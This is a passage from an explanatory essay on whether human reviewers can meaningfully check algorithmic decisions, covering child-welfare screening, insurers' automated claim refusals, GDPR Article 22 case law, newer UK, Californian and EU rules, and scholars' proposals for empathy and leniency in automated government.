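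This is close to Aristotle's method. The formula counts a criminal record because, across thousands of families, records are correlated with later removals. The screener asked whether this record was relevant to this allegation and decided that a prison sentence from ten years ago was not. She didn't need to feel sorry for the parent, although imagining the parent's ordinary life since then might have helped her see that the sentence was irrelevant. If Black parents in the county are more likely to have such records, ignoring old, irrelevant ones would also narrow the racial gap, even if nobody intended it.

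The example doesn't prove that this is how the gap narrowed. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had changed the tool by then. A screener who disregards a record might also miss a real warning. Nobody appears to have checked a large sample of these exceptions against what happened to the children.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the screeners' task differed from the tool's. The tool predicts up to two years ahead, while a screener has to consider whether a child is safe now. This is another example of the problem of omitted payoffs. A screener may need to send help immediately to a small child found alone at night despite a low score, or decide that a complaint about untidy hair doesn't need an investigator despite a high one.

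### The case against the tool

Some critics object to the tool even when people use it carefully. It predicts what agencies will do, such as removing a child, rather than abuse or neglect. If officials have watched some neighbourhoods more closely, the records contain more about families there, and the score reflects that past scrutiny. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this criticism and adds that the system itself exposes families to risk through surveillance and arbitrary decisions.

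Suppose two mothers have the same drinking problem. One pays for private treatment, and the other goes to a public clinic whose records the county holds. Only the second mother's treatment can count against her. A screener who thinks of this can correct for it, but she cannot look up the first mother's treatment, so she may never notice the unfair comparison. In November 2018, the county stopped using public benefits as a factor, which removed one such penalty for asking for help.

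The political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform have warned that governments might one day automate these decisions entirely to save money. The county says that it never lets the tool decide alone. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. The same *Algorithmic Harms* study cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

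### Doctors who sign refusals

US health insurers refuse to pay for care that they judge medically unnecessary, and a doctor usually has to approve the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether the test or treatment on each claim was on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. According to the report, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

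Cigna disputed this account. It said the program sped up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review came after treatment. That is a fair point about the patient's health, but the patient can still be left with the bill. One would also expect exceptions when a diagnosis doesn't match the list, because a doctor may have ordered an unusual test for a good reason that appears only in her notes.

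Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true when deciding whether their claims would succeed, so the ruling doesn't establish the facts.

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If so, staff had a strong reason not to act on what they knew about a patient, such as that an old man could not yet climb the stairs in his home.

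The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the prediction to override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without making any finding about how the tool was used.

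The families also allege that the tool has an error rate of 90 per cent, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. But the reversal rate among appealed refusals doesn't establish the error rate among all refusals. Suppose an insurer ends 1,000 stays, 100 of them wrongly, and only ten patients appeal, nine of whom were wrongly refused. Nine of the ten appeals succeed, although the insurer was wrong in one case in ten. An insurer that was wrong 900 times could produce the same result. The figure does suggest that many refusals are found to be wrong when properly reviewed, which is worrying if few patients appeal.

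California responded to such reports with a law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may decide that care is medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and what the treating clinician recommended. The duty to consider these matters more than the requirement that a clinician decide, because Cigna's refusals already carried a doctor's signature, and a doctor who signs without opening the file has not considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to obtain logs or files to prove a breach. It also covers only plans that the state regulates, which leaves out Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

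In January 2026, Medicare began an experiment called WISeR, in which private companies in six states use AI and other software to check whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, are justified before Medicare pays. Only a clinician can decide that a treatment is not justified. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. This arrangement deserves watching, given what happened at the Dutch benefits office, which had to earn back the cost of its checks.

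### Five differences between the reviewers

| | Allegheny's screeners | Cigna's doctors, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The caller's account and hundreds of items in county records | A batch of mismatched claims, with patients' files unopened |
| Time per case | Enough to take the call and search records, though not every record in detail | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Authority to depart | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Yes |
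| Incentives | A limited number of investigators, and fear of missing a child in danger | An employer that saves money on each refusal |
| Feedback | None about what happened to the family | Only if a patient appeals |

The two cases differ least in the row on authority. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a Cigna doctor lacked the power to approve a claim, but that power was useless because she had no time to find out which claims deserved approval. At naviHealth, if STAT's account is right, the staff knew more about each patient but were less free to act on what they knew.

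A reviewer with information, time and authority would pass the usual legal test of meaningful involvement. The test does not cover incentives or feedback, though incentives probably explain much of what goes wrong. A case may make the news if a screener wrongly drops a report, but rarely if she wrongly sends a family to an investigator. That might be why screeners caught scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, although De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this explanation.

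Feedback is poor in both settings. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners do not learn what became of the families, whether or not the county investigated them. The screener who ignored the old prison sentence would feel equally sure of herself whether she was always right or always wrong, so it is harder for her to learn which kinds of override correct errors and which add them.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. Worse, he thinks, the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Cigna's procedure, as reported, fits his description closely, though Cigna is a company, not a government. Allegheny's is a partial exception, because its staff did catch some serious errors. Green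 would require an agency to show evidence that its reviewers can do the job before it starts using a system. Allegheny County got its evidence by accident, after its system was already in use.

### College advisers with time to ask

Advisers at Georgia State University had most of what the insurance doctors lacked. In a trial that began in 2016, the university assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers and 517 to the ordinary service. The trained advisers had software that flagged at-risk students, met their students regularly, and had about 150 students each, half the usual number. After four years, their students had slightly better grades and more credits than the other group, and after six years, significantly more of them had graduated.

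In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much the advisers' own judgement contributed. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not know, and if it works better for that student because of that fact. For example, an adviser built a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult, but the same timetable would not have helped most other students.

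The notes also show advisers treating similar requests differently. One student was uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer. The adviser agreed, partly because the student had already managed two summer courses. Another student wanted a "break" from maths but needed the credits to stay on track, and the adviser persuaded the student to take maths anyway. A rule that always or never allowed postponement would have been wrong for one of these students.

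To look for such judgement, the researchers paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly identical. They then randomly swapped the advisers' actions within some pairs, and repeated this many times. If the real actions predicted later results better than the swapped ones, the actions must have carried some information, or had some effect, that the enrolment records did not explain. Five of the 20 types of action passed this test. They made up 67 per cent of the advisers' actions, and the researchers estimate that this share was potentially expert.

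The word "potentially" matters here, because Schechtman and colleagues prove that no one can establish expert targeting from numbers of this kind alone. Three of the five actions were associated with worse grades, which could mean that the advisers had spotted students in trouble or that the advice did harm. Students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably intend to come back anyway. The researchers also had no access to the risk scores that the advisers saw, and they compared students on their enrolment records, not their later grades. An adviser could therefore have passed the test by reacting only to last term's results, which software can easily read.

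In the advisers' notes, the researchers counted 241 reasons for four of the five actions. Of these, 109 concerned low engagement, such as a missed appointment, and a computer could record most of those. Only eight concerned personal circumstances, such as a student whose family had lost its home. These cases may matter most to the students involved, but they are too few to account for much of a rise in average results.

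The trial can't separate the effects of the software, the trained advisers and the smaller caseloads, because students in the special programme got all three. Ten other institutions took part in the same trial, and none showed a significant benefit. Many could not keep enough advisers to hold caseloads near 150.

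## Laws that require a human in the decision

Allegheny County chose to have people decide which families to investigate, but in the European Union a person sometimes has a legal right to demand human review. The main provision is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It covers companies as well as governments, and several countries outside Europe have passed similar laws. A borrower who is refused a loan can use Article 22 to get a human reviewer and a chance to object, but the article doesn't specify whether the reviewer may make an exception.

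### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

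In these situations, a human reviewer might not get involved until after the software has decided, and then only if the person affected asks. Of the three rights, the right to express a point of view is the closest to equity, because it lets people mention a fact that the system has no field for. But Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must do with that fact.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

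The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. Its first chance to interpret Article 22 was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

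If the court had accepted this, neither company would have had to give OQ a useful explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The court avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision.

The court reached that conclusion by applying three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's calculation did. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. This condition was met because the German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

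The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed to qualify for one of its exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. If a bank clerk confirms every refusal below a certain score, the score still falls under the article, because the automated decision came before the clerk saw the file. But whether the article applies depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. If loan officers read the files of low scorers and lend to half of them, the score hardly determines the result. Those applicants would lose their Article 22 rights against the agency but would probably still be better off. The court did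 not specify how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision.

### A nurse applies for a car loan

Jana, a hypothetical nurse, applies online to borrow €6,000 for a car. The bank's software approves anyone who scores at least 90 out of 100, and a credit agency gives her 84. She has moved four times in three years because her employer posts her to whichever of its hospitals is short of staff. The agency's formula treats frequent moves as a sign of risk. German law bars lenders from using a score based on addresses alone, but it allows addresses to count alongside other data if the person has been told.

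This is a case for equity in Aristotle's sense. Moving presumably counts against borrowers because some people move when they can't pay the rent or want to avoid creditors. Neither reason applies to a nurse whose employer keeps sending her to new towns.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, Jana's score counts as a decision because the bank refuses everyone below 90. The agency can't easily use the contract exception, since she has no contract with the agency. The bank can try to use it, but whether automation is necessary is debatable, since the bank could pay somebody to read applications. If an exception does apply, Jana can ask for a human to intervene, explain the moves and contest the result.

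She may have to do this twice, however, because Article 22 puts the duty on whichever organisation is responsible for the processing. An employee of the agency can check her score but can't lend her money, and the loan officer who decides on her loan probably doesn't know how the agency arrived at 84.

Someone subject to an automated decision also needs to know what counted against her. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her too poor a credit risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but other information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not properly explained its assessment, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the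 CJEU.

The CJEU decided that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision they don't understand. The explanation must be short and clear, so neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An organisation that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

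Such an explanation could help Jana a great deal. Suppose the agency tells her that she would have scored 93 with one address instead of four. She then knows to explain her addresses, when she might otherwise have written to the bank about her steady salary. Her separate right to correct false data doesn't help here, because all four addresses are accurate. But this kind of explanation covers only the data that the formula used, so it would not prompt a borrower to mention something important that the agency had never recorded.

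### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states resisted the change as well. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, reported that the first draft of their common position deleted it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second draft, says that this draft also keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

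The change would remove Jana's best argument against the bank, because it would no longer matter that the bank could pay somebody to read applications. She would keep her right to human review after a refusal. The change would affect whether a person looks at an application before the bank refuses it, when review can help people who would never complain.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to agree its own. *Kraj cookie bannera?*, an article in the Croatian business magazine Lider, reported that MEPs had tabled 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators wanted committee votes before February 2027. Article 22 remains unchanged until the member states and the Parliament agree on a text.

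### Britain, California and the AI Act

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the new data protection provisions are in force. A British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. But it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data.

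The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Signing refusals at roughly one a second, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act doesn't specify what authority, information or time a reviewer needs, and leaves ministers to make regulations about which cases count.

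California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty, since a manager who approves whatever the software proposes is nominally involved. The state's privacy regulations, whose requirements for automated decisions start to apply in January 2027, are more precise. They count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

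Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that assess borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

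Article 14 covers systems that only advise a human, which Article 22 often misses. But its duties fall on the maker, and it gives Jana no right to a hearing. It also does not yet apply to systems like the one that scored her. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026. That law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* had reported these dates as common ground in April.

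### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws are based on the assumption that a person can notice and correct a system's errors. Green found the same assumption throughout the 41 policies he surveyed, and thinks the evidence is against it.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Green objects that most of the government systems people worry about already have a human making the final decision, so these policies don't cover them. The policies also encourage agencies to add a nominal reviewer. Twelve of the policies let people request human review after a decision, but this only helps those who know about the right and have the means to use it, and the harm may be done before anyone reviews the decision.

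Fourteen policies, including all ten documents Green collected on American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, emphasise that staff are free to overrule the software. Green argues that people use this freedom badly, rejecting good recommendations and accepting bad ones. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

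The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines the word precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Most reviewers are already free to disagree, and Green thinks they mostly make decisions worse when they do. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Reviewers also find it hard to weigh a score against other information. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors.

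That last finding is a particular problem for equity, because the score often leaves out the fact that makes a case exceptional. A loan officer who sees a score of 84 at the top of Jana's file has to weigh her explanation against that number.

Green's other main objection is that requiring a human makes flawed systems look acceptable. His example is the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who challenged the secret risk score used at his sentencing. The court warned that such scores could be biased but allowed them as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld his sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is pointless.

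He also argues that human oversight shifts blame onto junior staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers for investigating badly, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had been careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them the software.

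Green wants the main safeguard to come earlier, when an agency decides whether to adopt a system. The agency would have to justify its choice in a public report. He does not conclude that governments should remove the humans or give up algorithms, but he would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the human's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

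| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly humans, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Humans alone |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly humans, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

Before having people and software work together, the agency would have to test the combination, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also have to keep monitoring the results. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must explain what they want to use and why, and the council decides after a public meeting.

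Testing the reviewers seems a better response to Cigna-style review than another law requiring a signature, because a test would quickly show that a doctor with one second per claim catches almost nothing. But testing would be slow and expensive for a small agency. It also needs a measure of success, and Green mentions accuracy and fairness as the usual ones. Neither measures whether reviewers recognise a justified exception, unless the agency deliberately includes some in the test cases.

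### Whether review can be made to work

Green accepts that better design may help, but says how much is an open question. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, roughly as Allegheny's screeners do. But he doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

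This is a strong objection when the reviewer has the same information as the software. A loan officer has almost no way of knowing whether 84 is the right score for someone with Jana's data. But he can telephone the hospital to find out whether her employer posted her to four different towns. Reviewers probably do best when they are asked to look for relevant facts the system lacks.

Some of the more recent evidence is also more favourable to human review than Green's survey. In *Better Together?* (2025), the randomised trial in child protection, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see a risk score. The trial compared workers with and without the score, as Green wants agencies to do. However, the trial in Dane County, also reported in 2025, found that giving judges a score did not significantly change how often they were wrong. The results support Green's demand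 for testing in each setting more than they support his general pessimism.

Neither trial tested the right that Article 22 gives people. A bank could test it by randomly assigning refusals that customers had contested to different forms of review. Some reviewers would see only the score, while others would see the customer's explanation first and have half an hour to check it. The bank could then compare how many refusals each group reversed and how many of the new borrowers repaid.

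A reviewer can also do harm by pursuing the wrong aim. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish between the people who choose a system for a social goal and the official who reviews its recommendations. For example, an employment service might use an algorithm to decide who gets training, partly to encourage groups that seldom improve their qualifications. An official who thinks the goal is to get as many people as possible into work may give the places to those with the best prospects. In the paper's simulation, reviewers could change the overall results considerably even when they could alter only a limited number of recommendations.

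Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that an organisation must define the reviewer's role clearly and explain what the system is meant to achieve. They are concerned that reviewers will frustrate the goals of those in charge, but reviewers also need this knowledge to make fair exceptions. Aristotle's judge cannot say that a case falls outside a rule's purpose without knowing that purpose. A loan officer who knows only that frequent movers score badly has no basis for treating a nurse who moves for work postings differently from a man who moves to avoid his creditors.

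### When the reviewer cannot depart from the rule

Suppose Jana gets everything she is entitled to under these laws. The agency explains how the moves affected her score, and a loan officer reads her letter, calls the hospital and agrees that her moves don't indicate whether she will repay. He then checks the bank's lending policy, which sets a minimum score of 90 that only the head of credit or someone more senior can waive. He refuses the loan again and tells her why. A human reviewed Jana's case, and she was able to state her view and contest the decision, so the bank has arguably complied with Article 22.

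The authority these laws require a reviewer to have is authority over the system's output. That is enough if the software made a mistake, such as counting somebody else's unpaid bill against Jana, but not if it correctly applied a rule that gives an unjust result. The reviewer then needs permission to depart from the rule, which Article 22, Article 14 and the British and Californian tests do not provide.

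A bank can let its staff waive a minimum score whenever it likes, because the score is its own policy. A public official may not have that option, because waiving a statutory condition without legal power breaks the law, even when the reason is sensible. Dutch officials and judges believed for years that the childcare benefits statute gave them no power to make exceptions, so more human reviewers would probably have confirmed the same repayment demands. A person facing such a demand needs a hardship clause or a court willing to apply the principle of proportionality.

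There are good reasons for data protection law not to give reviewers the power to waive rules. The GDPR applies to banks, schools, tax offices and online shops, and no general formula could cover when each of them should make an exception. If every reviewer could waive rules, outcomes would depend on who reviewed the case, as Selden complained of Chancery, and people who knew how to object would get most of the exceptions. The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that there should even be a general right to a human decision. It makes sense for laws on lending, benefits or taxation to grant the power instead, because legislators know what each rule in them is for.

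But those laws then have to include a power to waive the rule. An obvious place for it is a national law that authorises automated decisions under Article 22, because such a law must also protect the people affected. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU listed the minimum protections as accurate methods, secure data, human intervention, and a chance to state one's view and challenge the decision. The list does not include a power to waive the rule, but a parliament that authorises automated benefit decisions could put one in the same statute.

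## Proposals to keep listening and leniency in automated government

Jana's loan officer listened and agreed with her, but he had no power to lend her the money. Some legal scholars think governments should guarantee people this kind of hearing even when software makes the decision. Others would write forgiveness into the rules so that fewer people have to ask for it.

### A right to human empathy

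Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects software to take over many decisions that US officials make now, such as who qualifies for disability benefits. He mostly welcomes this, because officials do not make these decisions especially well. In one Social Security office, some judges granted fewer than 10 per cent of disability claims and others more than 90 per cent.

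He thinks existing law can cope. Courts already let a food inspector rely on a thermometer without explaining how thermometers work, and an agency could justify its software in the same way, by explaining what the software is for and showing that it does at least as well as the officials did. The comparison works better for disputes about accuracy than for a case where a shopkeeper accepts that her fridge was too warm but blames a power cut, because she is disputing the penalty rather than the reading.

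Coglianese worries most that an automated government could be accurate but cold. He proposes using some of the staff time that automation saves to listen to people. By one estimate he cites, US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with anyone outside their agencies. If software took over 10,000 claims that each took an official 20 minutes, it would free about 3,300 hours. If it refused 500 of those claims, the agency could give each of those claimants an hour with an official and still save about 2,800 hours.

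The legal basis would be the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Cheap, accurate software would pass that test easily, because whether anyone listened is not one of the factors. In The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, Coglianese suggests that where the stakes are high, courts could require agencies to offer contact with a person and practical help alongside the automated process.

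He prefers this to a right to a human decision because human decisions are often not empathic, and a right to them would preserve people's errors and biases for the sake of human contact. He would have software decide and a person listen. But he leaves it to the courts to define a right to empathy, and it is hard to see how they would enforce one, because a judge can check whether an agency offered a meeting but not whether the official tried to understand.

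The staff time that automation saves may also never be spent helping the public. Michigan's unemployment agency eliminated more than 400 jobs with the help of a fraud-detection system called MiDAS. Ranchordás recounts that MiDAS falsely accused about 34,000 people of fraud, and the agency demanded as much as $187,000 from some claimants. The agency sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and the 30-day appeal period often ended before they knew about the accusation. It left more than 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered.

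About 93 per cent of the fraud findings that MiDAS made without human review were wrong, though one study put the figure at 85 per cent. When a person was involved, 44 per cent were wrong, because staff often trusted the system. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but if the figures are roughly right, reviewers prevented many errors and still let through far too many. Michigan made the kind of savings Coglianese has in mind but did not spend them on listening to people.

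### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it in general.

The first ground is accuracy. People make mistakes too, and Huq argues that someone harmed by a bad tool is owed a better tool, which human review after the event may not provide. In his example, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes in 2018 because of community pressure, and the people who took over found far fewer.

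The second is that people should be able to take part in the decision and hear reasons. Huq questions the assumption that human contact is dignified. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), by Coglianese, quotes his description of having a powerful stranger air and rank one's failings, perhaps in a hurry or with dislike. Some people would rather deal with a machine. The mother of five in the Dutch benefits affair, who received letters from officials for eight years, might well have preferred that too.

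The third ground is that machines neither reason nor treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons either, for instance when police stop someone in the street. The fourth concerns wider effects on society, especially on who holds power, but he does not think these justify a general right either.

He also doubts that individual appeals reduce errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and that human reviewers wrongly raise some of them. Suppose software marks 1,000 pupils and gets 50 wrong. A hundred families appeal, and the reviewers correct 10 errors but also raise 30 grades that were right, so there are now 70 errors. Pupils whose parents did not complain are worse off by comparison.

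Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, rather than a human one, that also respects due process, privacy and equality. People would challenge the tool's overall performance, which would help everyone it affects. This is a good way to deal with a faulty tool, but it helps less with exceptions, because a well-calibrated score can be accurate for a group and still be a poor reason to jail a man who missed his hearings while in hospital.

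Huq partly allows for this, because he would not use machines for ethical or morally charged judgements. Deciding whether a rule's purpose covers a particular person is often such a judgement, so his limit seems to leave people to decide many exceptions. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people who cite human flaws as a reason to automate underrate the emotional and moral side of decisions about human beings.

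Coglianese and Huq agree more than they differ. Both would let software decide where it does better than people. Coglianese thinks people will still need human contact when the stakes are high, while Huq suspects the wish for it may be a habit that the next generation does not share.

### Understanding people beforehand and forgiving them afterwards

Ranchordás proposes that public authorities should have a duty, which she calls administrative empathy, to find out how citizens experience their services. She uses "empathy" to mean understanding a situation from several perspectives. She does not want officials to decide by emotion, and she thinks software designed to detect people's feelings could manipulate them.

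Part of the duty applies before anyone makes a decision. An agency should ask whether to automate a service at all, keep an offline route for people who cannot manage the online one, and design forms around the mistakes people make. France has a website that lists common mistakes by life event, such as moving house or losing a relative. In Estonia, the state uses its own records to identify births and offers parents the benefits they are entitled to. Parents only have to confirm, so they avoid the errors they might make when filling in a form. But Estonia is small, and its citizens trust the state with a great deal of linked data.

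The other part applies after something has gone wrong. Authorities should forgive good-faith mistakes when illness, extreme poverty or a similar hardship explains them. They might accept a late appeal, allow more time to find documents, hold another hearing, or require the agency to prove its software's findings. In January 2020, for instance, the Dutch Council of State excused people who had missed a deadline over a building permit, because the notice was under an inconspicuous tab on the official website headed "Other Information".

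Ranchordás says she is not proposing a mass of individual exceptions, which would create uncertainty and undo the efficiency of automation. Better forms are consistent with this because they help everyone, but her duty to forgive is harder to reconcile with it, because she also says that officials can identify exceptional hardship only case by case. If many benefit claimants are ill or very poor, there will be many such cases. She is probably best read as saying that the agency should first prevent as many mistakes as it can through design, so that the number left to forgive is manageable.

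### France's right to make a mistake

Her main example of forgiveness is a French law of August 2018, which gives people a *droit à l'erreur*, or right to make a mistake. It protects someone who breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual error when reporting their circumstances. The authority may not punish them with a fine or by withholding a benefit they are due if they correct the mistake on their own initiative, or by the deadline set when the authority asks them to correct it.

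The protection does not cover fraud or bad faith, which means breaking the rule deliberately. If there is a dispute, the authority has to prove the fraud or bad faith. The protection also excludes, among other things, penalties that EU law requires and breaches that directly affect health, safety or the environment. The government stressed that the right to make a mistake does not cover lateness, such as missing the deadline for a declaration.

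Suppose a woman forgets to report a pay rise and receives €150 a month too much in housing benefit for four months. When the office writes to her, she corrects her declaration. She still has to repay the €600, but the office cannot add a fine. The office can fine her if she forgets again two years later.

The French law distinguishes errors from crimes, a distinction Dutch officials ignored, and it puts the burden of proof on the government, which has the investigators. It might not have protected the Dutch families, though, because the benefits office reclaimed their allowances as money they had never been due, not as a penalty, and the French law does not prevent that.

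Limiting the rule to first mistakes makes it easy to automate, because software can check for earlier ones. But the limit fits badly with Ranchordás's concern for vulnerable people. A man with early dementia may make the same honest mistake three times, and the rule protects him only once. He needs an official who can see why he keeps making it.

Ranchordás wrote in 2022 that little was known outside France about how the right to make mistakes had worked, and that it might promise too much. A useful evaluation would count the penalties authorities dropped, and the people who qualified but still paid a fine because neither they nor the official thought of the right.

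### A day in robot court

Coglianese assumes that people need a human to listen to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how much a hearing matters when the judge is an algorithm. Their 1,710 American participants each read about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearings, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

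Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 and, on average, gave the algorithm about half a point less than the human. A hearing added 0.3 points to the rating, as did a decision that people could understand. A second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail case, gave similar results, with a gap of 0.58 points between human and algorithm. The benefit of a hearing was not detectably smaller when John could talk only to a computer.

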